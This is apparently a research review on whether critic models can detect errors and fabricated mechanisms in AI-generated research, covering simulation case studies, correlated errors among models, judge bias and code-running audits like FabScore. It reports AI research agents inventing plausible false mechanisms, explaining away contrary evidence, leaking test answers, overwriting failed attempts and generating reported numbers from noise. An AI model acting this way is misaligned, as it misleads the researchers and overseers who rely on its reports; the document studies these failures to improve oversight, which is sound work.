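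To test what causes the spread, Eulig pooled the data from many episodes and removed the latest 5% of photons from each event. This cut the muon spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Most of the spread therefore comes from a few late photons, such as scattered light and light from secondary particles, and the geometry of the track can't explain it.

The agent's result still counted as correct, because the spread does separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres. Anyone who checked only whether the method worked at those distances would have accepted the report. Checking whether the agent was honest about contrary evidence might not have helped either, because the agent had just rejected a false belief for the right reason.

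To catch this error from the explanation alone, a critic would have needed to know that track geometry should produce a spread of a few nanoseconds at most. With the table as well, it could have compared 10–15 with 6.73. In four of the seven cases, including this one, the agent's own table contradicted its explanation. In one of those four, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that the pattern had reversed at 25 metres, attributed this to photon scattering and still called its measure robust. The three Prompt A cases are harder to catch because the number that refutes the explanation didn't exist until Eulig computed it. A critic would have had to compute it too, or work out from the physics that the agents' time window was misleading.

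So the argument holds strictly for only some fabricated mechanisms. For others, the evidence is available but nobody compares it with the explanation. *Agon* (2026), which describes a multi-agent research system, reports similar cases of "plausible false attribution", where an agent explains away bad evidence with a plausible story. The shared workspace contained the information that would expose the error, but the designers had not given any agent the job of drawing the inference.

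### Testing a mechanism under another condition

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, which tests an explanation under a condition that the agent didn't use to justify it. In episode 19, it works like this:

1. **Extract the mechanism.** The agent claims that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds.
2. **Derive a directional prediction.** If geometry is the cause, the muon spread should exceed the electron spread by more at 10 metres than at 20.
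3. **Find or produce the data.** The agent had already run the simulation at 10 metres. Otherwise, one more run would be enough.
4. **Score the prediction.** The difference at 10 metres is only 0.21 nanoseconds, and the clear separation appears at the larger distances. The prediction fails, so a person should review the explanation before anyone accepts it.

The wording of the prediction can affect whether an episode passes. If step 2 had predicted only that muons have the larger spread at 10 metres, episode 19 would have passed, because 6.73 is more than 6.52.

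The check's result also depends on sample size. At 10 metres, the order of the two spreads reversed in 10 of 25 runs, so a single run could pass or fail almost by chance. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash episode with the reversal at 25 metres, the check flagged the explanation because electrons had the larger spread in that run. When Eulig pooled the runs, muons had the larger spread, so the agent's rule would have passed at that distance with more data.

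The regime-shift check flagged four of the seven cases. For the three Prompt A cases, Eulig used a companion recomputation, which calculates from the agent's own data a measure already known to be sound. The agents had said that electrons produce the sharper burst, but the nanosecond measure showed the opposite. The recomputation requires knowing a sound measure in advance, so it is useful for replications and settled physics but not for a new discovery.

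Together the checks flagged all seven cases. But Eulig built the checks after classifying the episodes, so this result doesn't show how many cases they would catch in new work. He also doesn't report how often the checks flag sound explanations. Neither check can confirm that a mechanism is true, because a wrong mechanism may make the same prediction as the right one under every condition tested.

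A critic model could in principle run the regime-shift check itself, but the second step may be difficult. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) studied agents that had to find the cause of an effect through experiments, when only the researchers knew the mechanism. The agents often reached the wrong conclusion even though their own records contained evidence that distinguished the possible causes. In separate tests, models could interpret such evidence and find it in a full record, but they couldn't work out what they should observe if each of their candidate hypotheses were true.

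In simple settings, some current models can choose an experiment that distinguishes between two possible mechanisms. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) put models in simulated worlds with altered physics. In one, a red ball and a blue ball changed color when they collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colors, or each might have been flipping independently between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would turn blue if balls flip and stay red if they swap, and both stayed red.

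In the same study's control world, which had ordinary physics, 36.1% of the models' reports either claimed altered laws that didn't exist or gave unsupported explanations. For instance, a DeepSeek model attributed a ball's longer travel on a gray tile to lower friction, but the ball had already been moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result equally well.

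If there is no neighbouring condition to test, Eulig suggests using known limits. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) describes an engineering model of a device that matched the measurements even though it created energy from nothing. A single simulation comparing the power going in with the power coming out exposed the fault.

### Experiments on models that judge explanations

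Eulig's study is good evidence that generators can attach false mechanisms to correct results. It can't show how common this is, because it covers one simulation, with five episodes per prompt for Claude and one per prompt for each Gemini model. Eulig also classified every episode himself, after the fact. The most important limitation here is that the study had no critic model. Eulig warns that verifier models and debates between agents can endorse a coherent but wrong argument because they work from the stated reasoning, but he didn't test this.

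Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed part of the claim in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, testing whether an explanation can sway a critic that can also see the evidence. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given a plain justification and 28.6% when given a step-by-step chain of reasoning.

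The explanations also made the judges less likely to reject *correct* answers. On average, the judges became more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in how well they told right from wrong. Explanations taken from a different question had the opposite effect, so the judges were responding to the content and not just to the extra text. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation, although explanations misled Luna on a separate dataset. Warning the judges or having them solve the question first helped only some models.

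This suggests that the generator's explanation can weaken a check that a critic with access to data could have made from the evidence. But judging an answer about an image is very different from judging a research paper.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) came closer to the research setting in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They used a language model to edit nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing so that the results, conclusions and main findings no longer supported one another. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim, and others added a conclusion that no experiment supported. They then compared automatic reviews of the edited and original papers. The faults had no significant effect on how much the reviews discussed soundness, how critical they were or what scores they gave.

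Here the conflict was visible in the text, so these reviewers failed at an easier task than recognising an invented mechanism that is consistent with everything in the paper. However, the reviewers were 2025 systems, and later gains on CRED suggest that current critics would do better. Dycke and Gurevych also measured average changes in the reviews, not how often a reviewer named the planted fault.

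A wrong explanation is likely to be harder to notice when the answer is right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this by asking each of ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then asking the same model to judge what it had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average score was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. When the explanation was meant to be incomplete instead of wrong, the average was −0.08. These scores are hard to interpret because a model may have failed to write the flawed explanation it was asked for. The test also used each model as its own critic, so it doesn't measure how well one model judges another.

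Two studies had one model check another's explanations. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), one small open model explained the output of a machine learning system and another checked the explanation. In the best pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b wrote the explanations and Alibaba's qwen3:30b blocked 164 of the 209 wrong ones, or about 78%. A DeepSeek model was a poor checker because it tended to accept wrong explanations. So a model can catch many of a peer's false explanations, but it is probably easier to check an account of what a program computed than an account of why an experiment came out as it did.

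*Solver to System* (2026) used a critic to judge the reasons behind correct verdicts, which is close to what Eulig's cases require. Agents running on Gemini Flash models had to decide whether simulation code was valid. When an agent correctly rejected faulty code, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether it had given the right reason. A human expert independently examined 20 of the cases and found the judge broadly reliable. But the judge effectively had the answer, because it was given the valid version of the code and a human note on the expected symptom, neither of which a critic in an automated research system would have.

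Optimising hypotheses to satisfy a critic that lacks the evidence can make them less likely to be true. Yang and Shi had an optimiser repeatedly revise a generator's instructions to raise the novelty and quality scores that Claude Opus gave the resulting hypotheses. The scores rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true was 46–68% lower than when the generator was simply asked for hypotheses. This happened with all three generators and on both benchmarks.

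Each hypothesis came with a one-sentence reason. When Yang and Shi removed these reasons, the judge still preferred the optimised hypotheses in four of six comparisons, so the explanations were not the main cause of its preference. The judge favoured claims that sounded novel, and the optimised instructions had banned two kinds of claim as too obvious, although those kinds were true most often. GPT-6 Astra, as a second judge, gave the optimised hypotheses higher scores for novelty but lower scores for quality in all six comparisons, so it seems to have detected part of the problem without seeing the tables. These results come from a single run of the optimiser.

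No published experiment seems to have measured how often a critic flags a fabricated mechanism in a peer's research report. The claim that critics can't recognise such mechanisms from the explanation alone is therefore an inference. It is close to certain when the explanation would read the same whether the mechanism was true or false and the critic has no relevant knowledge. It is much less certain when a capable critic knows the field well, or when the report's own tables contradict the explanation.

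Researchers could test this argument directly by giving critics reports like Eulig's in three forms: the explanation alone, the explanation with the agent's tables, and the explanation with the tables and access to the simulator. They would also need to include sound explanations to measure false alarms. If the argument is right, recall on cases like episode 19 should rise once the critic has the tables, while recall on cases like those under Prompt A should stay low until the critic can use the simulator.

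Researchers could get enough cases by borrowing a method from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which planted known errors in valid reasoning about software vulnerabilities to see whether a judge would find them. Because planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, the test would also need mechanisms that generators had invented themselves.

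## The case that similar training makes agreement weak evidence

A critic that has the tables and the simulator may still interpret the results the way the generator did. In Eulig's muon experiment, three separate Claude agents chose much the same misleading time window and drew the same wrong conclusion from it. If one of them had reviewed another's report, it could have rerun the analysis, got the same numbers and approved the report.

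If a critic's errors are correlated with the generator's, meaning both are wrong together more often than their separate error rates predict, the critic tends to fail on the drafts where it is needed, those containing the generator's errors.

### What shared errors do to an approval

Suppose again that a generator gets 20 of 100 drafts wrong and a critic misses 20% of those errors, but that the critic now raises no false alarms. It approves 84 drafts, of which 80 (95%) are correct. If a draft needs approval from three such critics, and they miss errors independently, the expected number of wrong drafts approved falls from 4 to 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16.

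If no critic can detect 10 of the 20 errors, and each critic still misses 20% of the other 10, then one critic lets through 10 + 2 = 12 wrong drafts on average, and three let through 10 + 0.08 = 10.08.

| | Wrong drafts approved, per 100 written | Share of approved drafts that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, independent misses | 4 | 95% |
| Three critics, independent misses | 0.16 | 99.8% |
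| One critic, half the errors invisible | 12 | 87% |
| Three critics, half the errors invisible | 10.1 | 89% |

With the blind spot, the second and third critics together add two points of confidence, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general formula for the ceiling. If a share *p* of the work is sound before review, and no critic can see a share *b* of the errors, confidence after approval can't exceed

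p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

Here *p* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, which gives 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%.

This example exaggerates the effect of correlation, because hiding half of the errors also makes each critic worse, so that it misses 12 of the 20 errors (60%) instead of 4. Holding the average miss rate at 20% isolates the effect of correlation. If no critic can see 2 of the errors, and each misses an average of 2 of the other 18 at random, one critic still lets through 4 wrong drafts, as in the independent case, but three let through 2.02 instead of 0.16. Han shows more generally that correlation among critics doesn't affect the first check but makes later checks much less effective, because the errors that get past the first critic are disproportionately those that all the critics miss.

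A laboratory can still overrate its first critic. If the critic misses 20% of planted errors in a test but cannot detect half of the errors the laboratory's own generator makes, its true miss rate is 60%, as in the example. Han therefore says the laboratory must measure the miss rate on its own generator's errors, as *Checking the Checkers* also recommended for verifiers in reinforcement learning.

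Adding critics can even do harm if they sometimes reject sound work. In Han's model, this happens when errors that nearly always pass are more common than sound drafts that nearly always pass. After enough critics, each additional one removes a larger share of the remaining sound drafts than of the remaining wrong ones. These are mathematical results checked on synthetic data, so they show what correlation would do, not how correlated real critics are.

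Critics can also be useful despite shared errors. In the worst case above, one critic still raises confidence from 80% to 87%, and all its objections are correct, though it makes 8 instead of 16.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and asked how often they had picked the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards:

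- On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Random picks would coincide a third of the time. The models coincided 60% of the time.
- On a HuggingFace leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The models coincided 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. Their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

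More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression found that on Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models do. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company adds about 7, and a shared architecture adds about 8.

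It is easy to measure this badly, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, take two models that are each right on 80 of 100 four-option questions. If independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3 of those 4. The expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80 questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.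 A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities each model gives the options, so it doesn't treat two models that narrowly prefer different answers as opposites. Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more similar to other developers' models, which is consistent with the regression on the leaderboards.

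More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right on 91–93% of the 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

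A standard formula turns such correlations into a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

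The same formula applies to repeated reviews by one model. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer combines five reviews written by o4-mini. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the five would be worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent reviews. Hossain and colleagues point out that the formula describes how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

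### The Colombian law benchmark

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. On the 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

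Majority voting helped, but much less than it would have if the models had erred independently. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, about ten points above the 15 models' average accuracy of 75%, and it beat 11 of them. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so voting brought less than half the possible gain. Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help because models fail together. The vote lost to Gemini partly because it gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest, which makes independent voters a fairer comparison.

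How far the 87% exceeds chance depends on what it measures. If it is the share of pairs of failing models that chose the same wrong option, chance would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance would give about two thirds when two or three models fail, and 100% when only one does.

Some shared errors also come from the test. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark asked about an official resolution that the models had not been given, another depended on a ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Independently trained models would fail these questions too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions on a widely used test where at least 36 of 37 models gave the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or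 more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they can't explain agreement across thousands of other questions.

A larger problem is that uniform random guessing is a weak baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would often choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right, and that more accurate models may choose them for that reason. Kohli provides a more informative human baseline. On the same sentences, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes, against 2.2 for the models. This comparison favors the humans, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the models are more alike than question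 difficulty alone would explain.

### Where shared errors could come from

The best-measured cause of shared errors is a common parent model. When a developer builds two models from the same base, both inherit the base's errors. On Helm, a Llama model that reads images and a closely related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both failed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families.

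The effect of model family isn't consistent, however. Among small open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues found more correlation within families on one dataset and slightly less on another. Frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. On the Colombian benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

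Shared training data is a natural explanation for agreement between models from different companies. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so a common misconception in that text could end up in all their models. This is a conjecture, because outsiders can't compare the training sets. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both failed. The companies had announced no connection between the two models. Shared data, a shared parent model, or training one model on the other's answers could each explain the overlap, but the answers alone don't show which is the cause.

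Human feedback could also make models alike. Developers pay raters to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. If raters for different developers reward the same confident style or share the same misunderstanding, different models will learn it. The evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that a single model's outputs vary less after this kind of training, but a model can become more repetitive without sharing more errors with other models.

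In the one controlled experiment, Hossain and colleagues trained each of three small open-weight models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence against the idea that such training is enough to make models err alike, but it can't rule out an effect in frontier models, which are trained far more extensively.

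A developer may also tune a model on answers written by another company's model, which could copy that model's errors along with its skills. This would explain why separately developed models share odd mistakes, but it is also conjecture.

None of these causes may be needed to explain the link with accuracy. As models improve, they stop failing the easy questions, and the ones they still fail are hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked. Even models with nothing in common might fail the same ones. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found that the correlation between frontier models barely changed. But they measured difficulty by how weaker models had done, which is a poor guide to what is hard for a strong model. They say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

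It is well established that models share errors, but much less clear that similar training is the reason. An error that no critic can detect gets through whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy would work. If shared errors came mainly from a common parent model, a critic from another family would avoid many of them. But an equally capable critic from another company may avoid few of them if models share more errors as they become more capable.

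### From sharing an error to approving it

A critic only has to judge an answer, not produce one, so when asked to look for faults it might notice a mistake it would have made itself, just as people find errors in their own old drafts. Suppose that in the earlier example the critic would have made 10 of the generator's 20 errors itself, but catches half of those on review. It then approves 7 wrong drafts instead of 12 (5 with shared errors and 2 with others), and an approved draft has a 92% chance of being correct.

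The results on shared answers don't show which of these figures is closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues studied models as judges, but they used the judge's own answers as the answer key. They counted a judge as approving a wrong answer whenever it had given the same one, so they assumed that a judge approves the errors it shares. Hossain and colleagues measured whether judges share errors with one another, as did Kohli, but that matters more for the value of a second critic than for the value of the first.

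Goel and colleagues had 39 models write free-text answers to difficult questions and asked nine judge models whether each answer was right, without showing them the correct one. They used a multiple-choice version of the test to measure the models' accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84, and after controlling for accuracy it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

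This is good evidence that similarity biases a judge's overall marks. But each mark counts approvals of both right and wrong answers, so a similar model could have gained partly because the judge recognised more of its correct answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias among four open-weight model families, with judges favouring their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after correcting for answer quality. Those judges were choosing between two answers, which is again a different task from spotting that one is wrong.

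The most direct test used medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from six small open-weight models and had each model judge all of them. The judge worked in a fresh session and didn't know which model had written the answer. Even after the team adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

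Jin and colleagues also asked the models to solve the question again without seeing the earlier answer. When the earlier answer was wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it 79% of the time. So hiding the generator's answer from the critic, which should prevent it from influencing the critic, did little to make the critic's answer independent.

These results support the claim that a critic that shares an error tends to approve it, but only when critic and generator are the same model. They don't show how much of the effect remains between two models of one family, or between two frontier models from different companies. Han cites a 2025 study of 14 open models that points the other way. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, yet they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. If that holds more widely, part of what looks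 like a shared blind spot is a model's tendency not to correct its own work, which wouldn't affect a fresh copy.

Critics also approve wrong answers for reasons unrelated to shared errors. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback, which looks like general leniency. The distinction between leniency and shared errors affects how much adding critics helps. If three critics each miss 75% of errors, 42% of errors pass all three when the misses are independent, compared with 75% when the critics all miss the same errors.

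Some errors are also hard to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers and found that stronger generators' wrong answers were harder to detect because they contained fewer obvious faults, such as self-contradictions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model tended to approve answers but readily rejected another source's answer when it was clearly wrong. A capable generator's errors may therefore get past a peer because they are subtle, in which case a differently trained model would miss them too.

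### From multiple choice to research reports

The leaderboard results probably overstate how often two models would independently write the same false claim in a paper. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often choose the same one. A research report can be wrong in many more ways. Two models that both misread an experiment may explain it differently, and a person comparing their explanations would then see that at least one was wrong.

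Shared errors also occur outside multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models gave probabilities for 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an outcome that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A forecast is also a single number, which is still very different from an explanation.

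A critic only has to find the generator's explanation plausible to agree with it, and two models may well find the same explanation plausible even if they would have produced different ones. Ding and colleagues make this argument about systems in which several agents debate. If the agents come from one model, a false claim that convinces one will probably convince the others, and further rounds of discussion then produce agreement without adding evidence. They accept that debate can expose errors when agents genuinely disagree, but they worry that shared training makes such disagreement less common. They infer this from how developers build the models and don't measure how much disagreement is lost.

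If the argument is right, it should apply to some faults more than others. A generator that divides by four instead of five has probably made a slip, and there is little reason to expect a second copy of the same model to repeat it. The same goes for a penalty that the code computes but never applies. A fabricated mechanism is more likely to reflect something the model learned, such as which explanations usually accompany which results, and a critic with similar training will have learned it too. High recall on planted slips would then be a poor guide to how well the same critic catches a peer's fabricated mechanisms.

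## Whether access to code and logs lets critics catch fabrications

A critic model can use code and logs to check what an experiment did, even if it shares the generator's assumptions about what should happen. For example, a second copy of the generator would make the same assumptions about why the shortcut project's penalty should work, but it could still find from the code that the program never applies the penalty.

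A text-only critic reads only the manuscript. Some critics can also read the code and logs, and an executing critic can run the code or recompute results from the data as well. None of the main studies tested one critic on the same papers with all three levels of access, so a comparison has to draw on studies that differ in their critics, papers and faults.

### Text-only referees at an agent-run journal

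Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a trial in which agents reviewed one another's work. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv, reports the trial. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and they wrote 936 studies with code and data. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

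The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the identical objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their recall was therefore 69%, but their false-alarm rate was 62.5%. If they reviewed 100 drafts, of which 20 were flawed, the expected results would be:

| | Referees object | Referees don't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 13.75 | 6.25 | 20 |
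| Sound drafts | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 63.75 | 36.25 | 100 |

An objection from the referees would raise the probability that a draft is flawed from 20% to only 21.6% (13.75 / 63.75), and no objection would lower it to 17.2%. An editor would therefore learn very little from the referees, even though they caught most of the flaws.

With only 16 drafts of each kind, the true rates could be quite different. For example, the results are compatible with referees catching 80% of flaws and objecting to 45% of corrected drafts. At those rates, an objection would raise the probability that a draft is flawed to 31%.

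The corrected drafts were also an unusually hard test because they disclosed the limitation, so a referee who objected to one was often pointing to a real weakness. Sound drafts without such a weakness would probably attract fewer objections, so 62.5% may be too high for ordinary work. But detecting fabrication requires separating drafts that admit a problem from drafts that hide it, and the referees failed to do this. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

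Other text-only judges in the study also did badly. Maier reports that all 21 hosted configurations failed a sanity check against text with its words scrambled.

### Reading the code and logs

When the referees at the same journal stopped working during a credit outage, the agent editor read the code of three submissions in the queue. Within 15 minutes it had found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each one. In the first, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

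After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. These cases show that reading code can expose serious faults quickly, but they don't give a recall or a false-alarm rate.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured both. They studied two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. To make sure the models hadn't seen the task in training, they invented one, in which a system receives sequences of colored shapes and has to learn the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting them. They looked for four faults:

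- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** choosing test datasets on which it is easy to score well.
- **Data leakage:** letting test data influence training, so that the test no longer measures how well the method works on new data.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting whichever measure of success makes the method look best.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** trying several methods on the test data and reporting only the best result.

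To check for leakage, the researchers mislabeled some of the test data without telling the systems. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly should score 80%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in two such runs. It had used only part of the dataset or made up its own, rather than training on the test data. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the change of data.

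To test for selection bias, Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project and asked which was best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked this version in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. Such a bias may be invisible in the manuscript, because a paper that reports the best of 20 runs can be identical to one that reports its only run.

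Luo and colleagues then tested whether a critic could find the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The critic was a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, several generations behind the best models of late 2026. They gave it the task description, rules for detecting the fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

| Fault | Recall, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Recall, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
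|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The critic's overall accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone and 74.0% when it also had the code and logs, compared with 50% for guessing. If 20% of drafts had a given fault, an objection based on the paper alone would raise the probability of that fault to only 21%, about the same as for the agent journal's referees. With the code and logs, an objection would raise it to 39%, and the critic's approval would lower it to 7%. Access to the code and logs therefore makes the critic useful, but most of its objections would still be wrong.

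The data leakage result is partly due to the study's design. Leakage was rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues planted it by changing the code to put test data in the training set and altering the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, no critic could have found the leak without the code or logs. They also planted metric misuse by hand.

The results for selection bias are probably a better guide to how a critic would perform on a system's own faults. With access to code and logs, recall more than doubled, from 32% to 67%, while false alarms hardly changed. The critic could check the paper against the logs, which list the runs the paper leaves out. The false-alarm rate for benchmark selection was still 42%, perhaps because whether a benchmark suits a research question is a judgement that can't be made from the code alone.

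The critic always knew which fault to look for, which would make its task easier than an open-ended review. It always received the code and logs together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped more. It also never ran the code.

### Running the code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, went a step further and gave the job to a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands. Their system, FabScore, audits a paper in four stages:

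1. **Result extraction.** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a separate claim.
2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code and any existing logs. If these clearly confirm or contradict a claim, it settles the claim without running anything.
3. **Code execution.** It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that are still open.
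4. **Verdict.** It marks each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated. A claim is unverifiable if the agent finds no relevant code or too little evidence.

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" broadly. The term covers code that uses different data ("data fabrication") or follows a different procedure ("experiment fabrication") than the paper describes, as well as reported numbers that the experiment didn't produce ("result fabrication"). In most of their cases, therefore, the code departs from the paper.

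One paper in their sample reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points, and defined it as the share of trials in which the program reached its goal. The evaluation script generated this rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any successes. Running the script gives a success rate of about 85%, so a critic that only compared its output with the paper would accept the number. Critics that run the code therefore need to read it too.

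Chen and colleagues audited 144 papers, including 54 from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and people could help.

| Source | Year | Papers | Papers with a fabrication | Claims fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 30 | 43.3% | under 14% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 30 | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 27 | 59.3% | 27% for accepted and rejected together |
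| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 27 | 81.5% | |
| FARS | 2026 | 30 | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Of the 6,978 claims in these papers, FabScore verified 50.0%, marked 21.2% as fabricated and could not settle the other 28.8%. FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and more elaborate design may explain this, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

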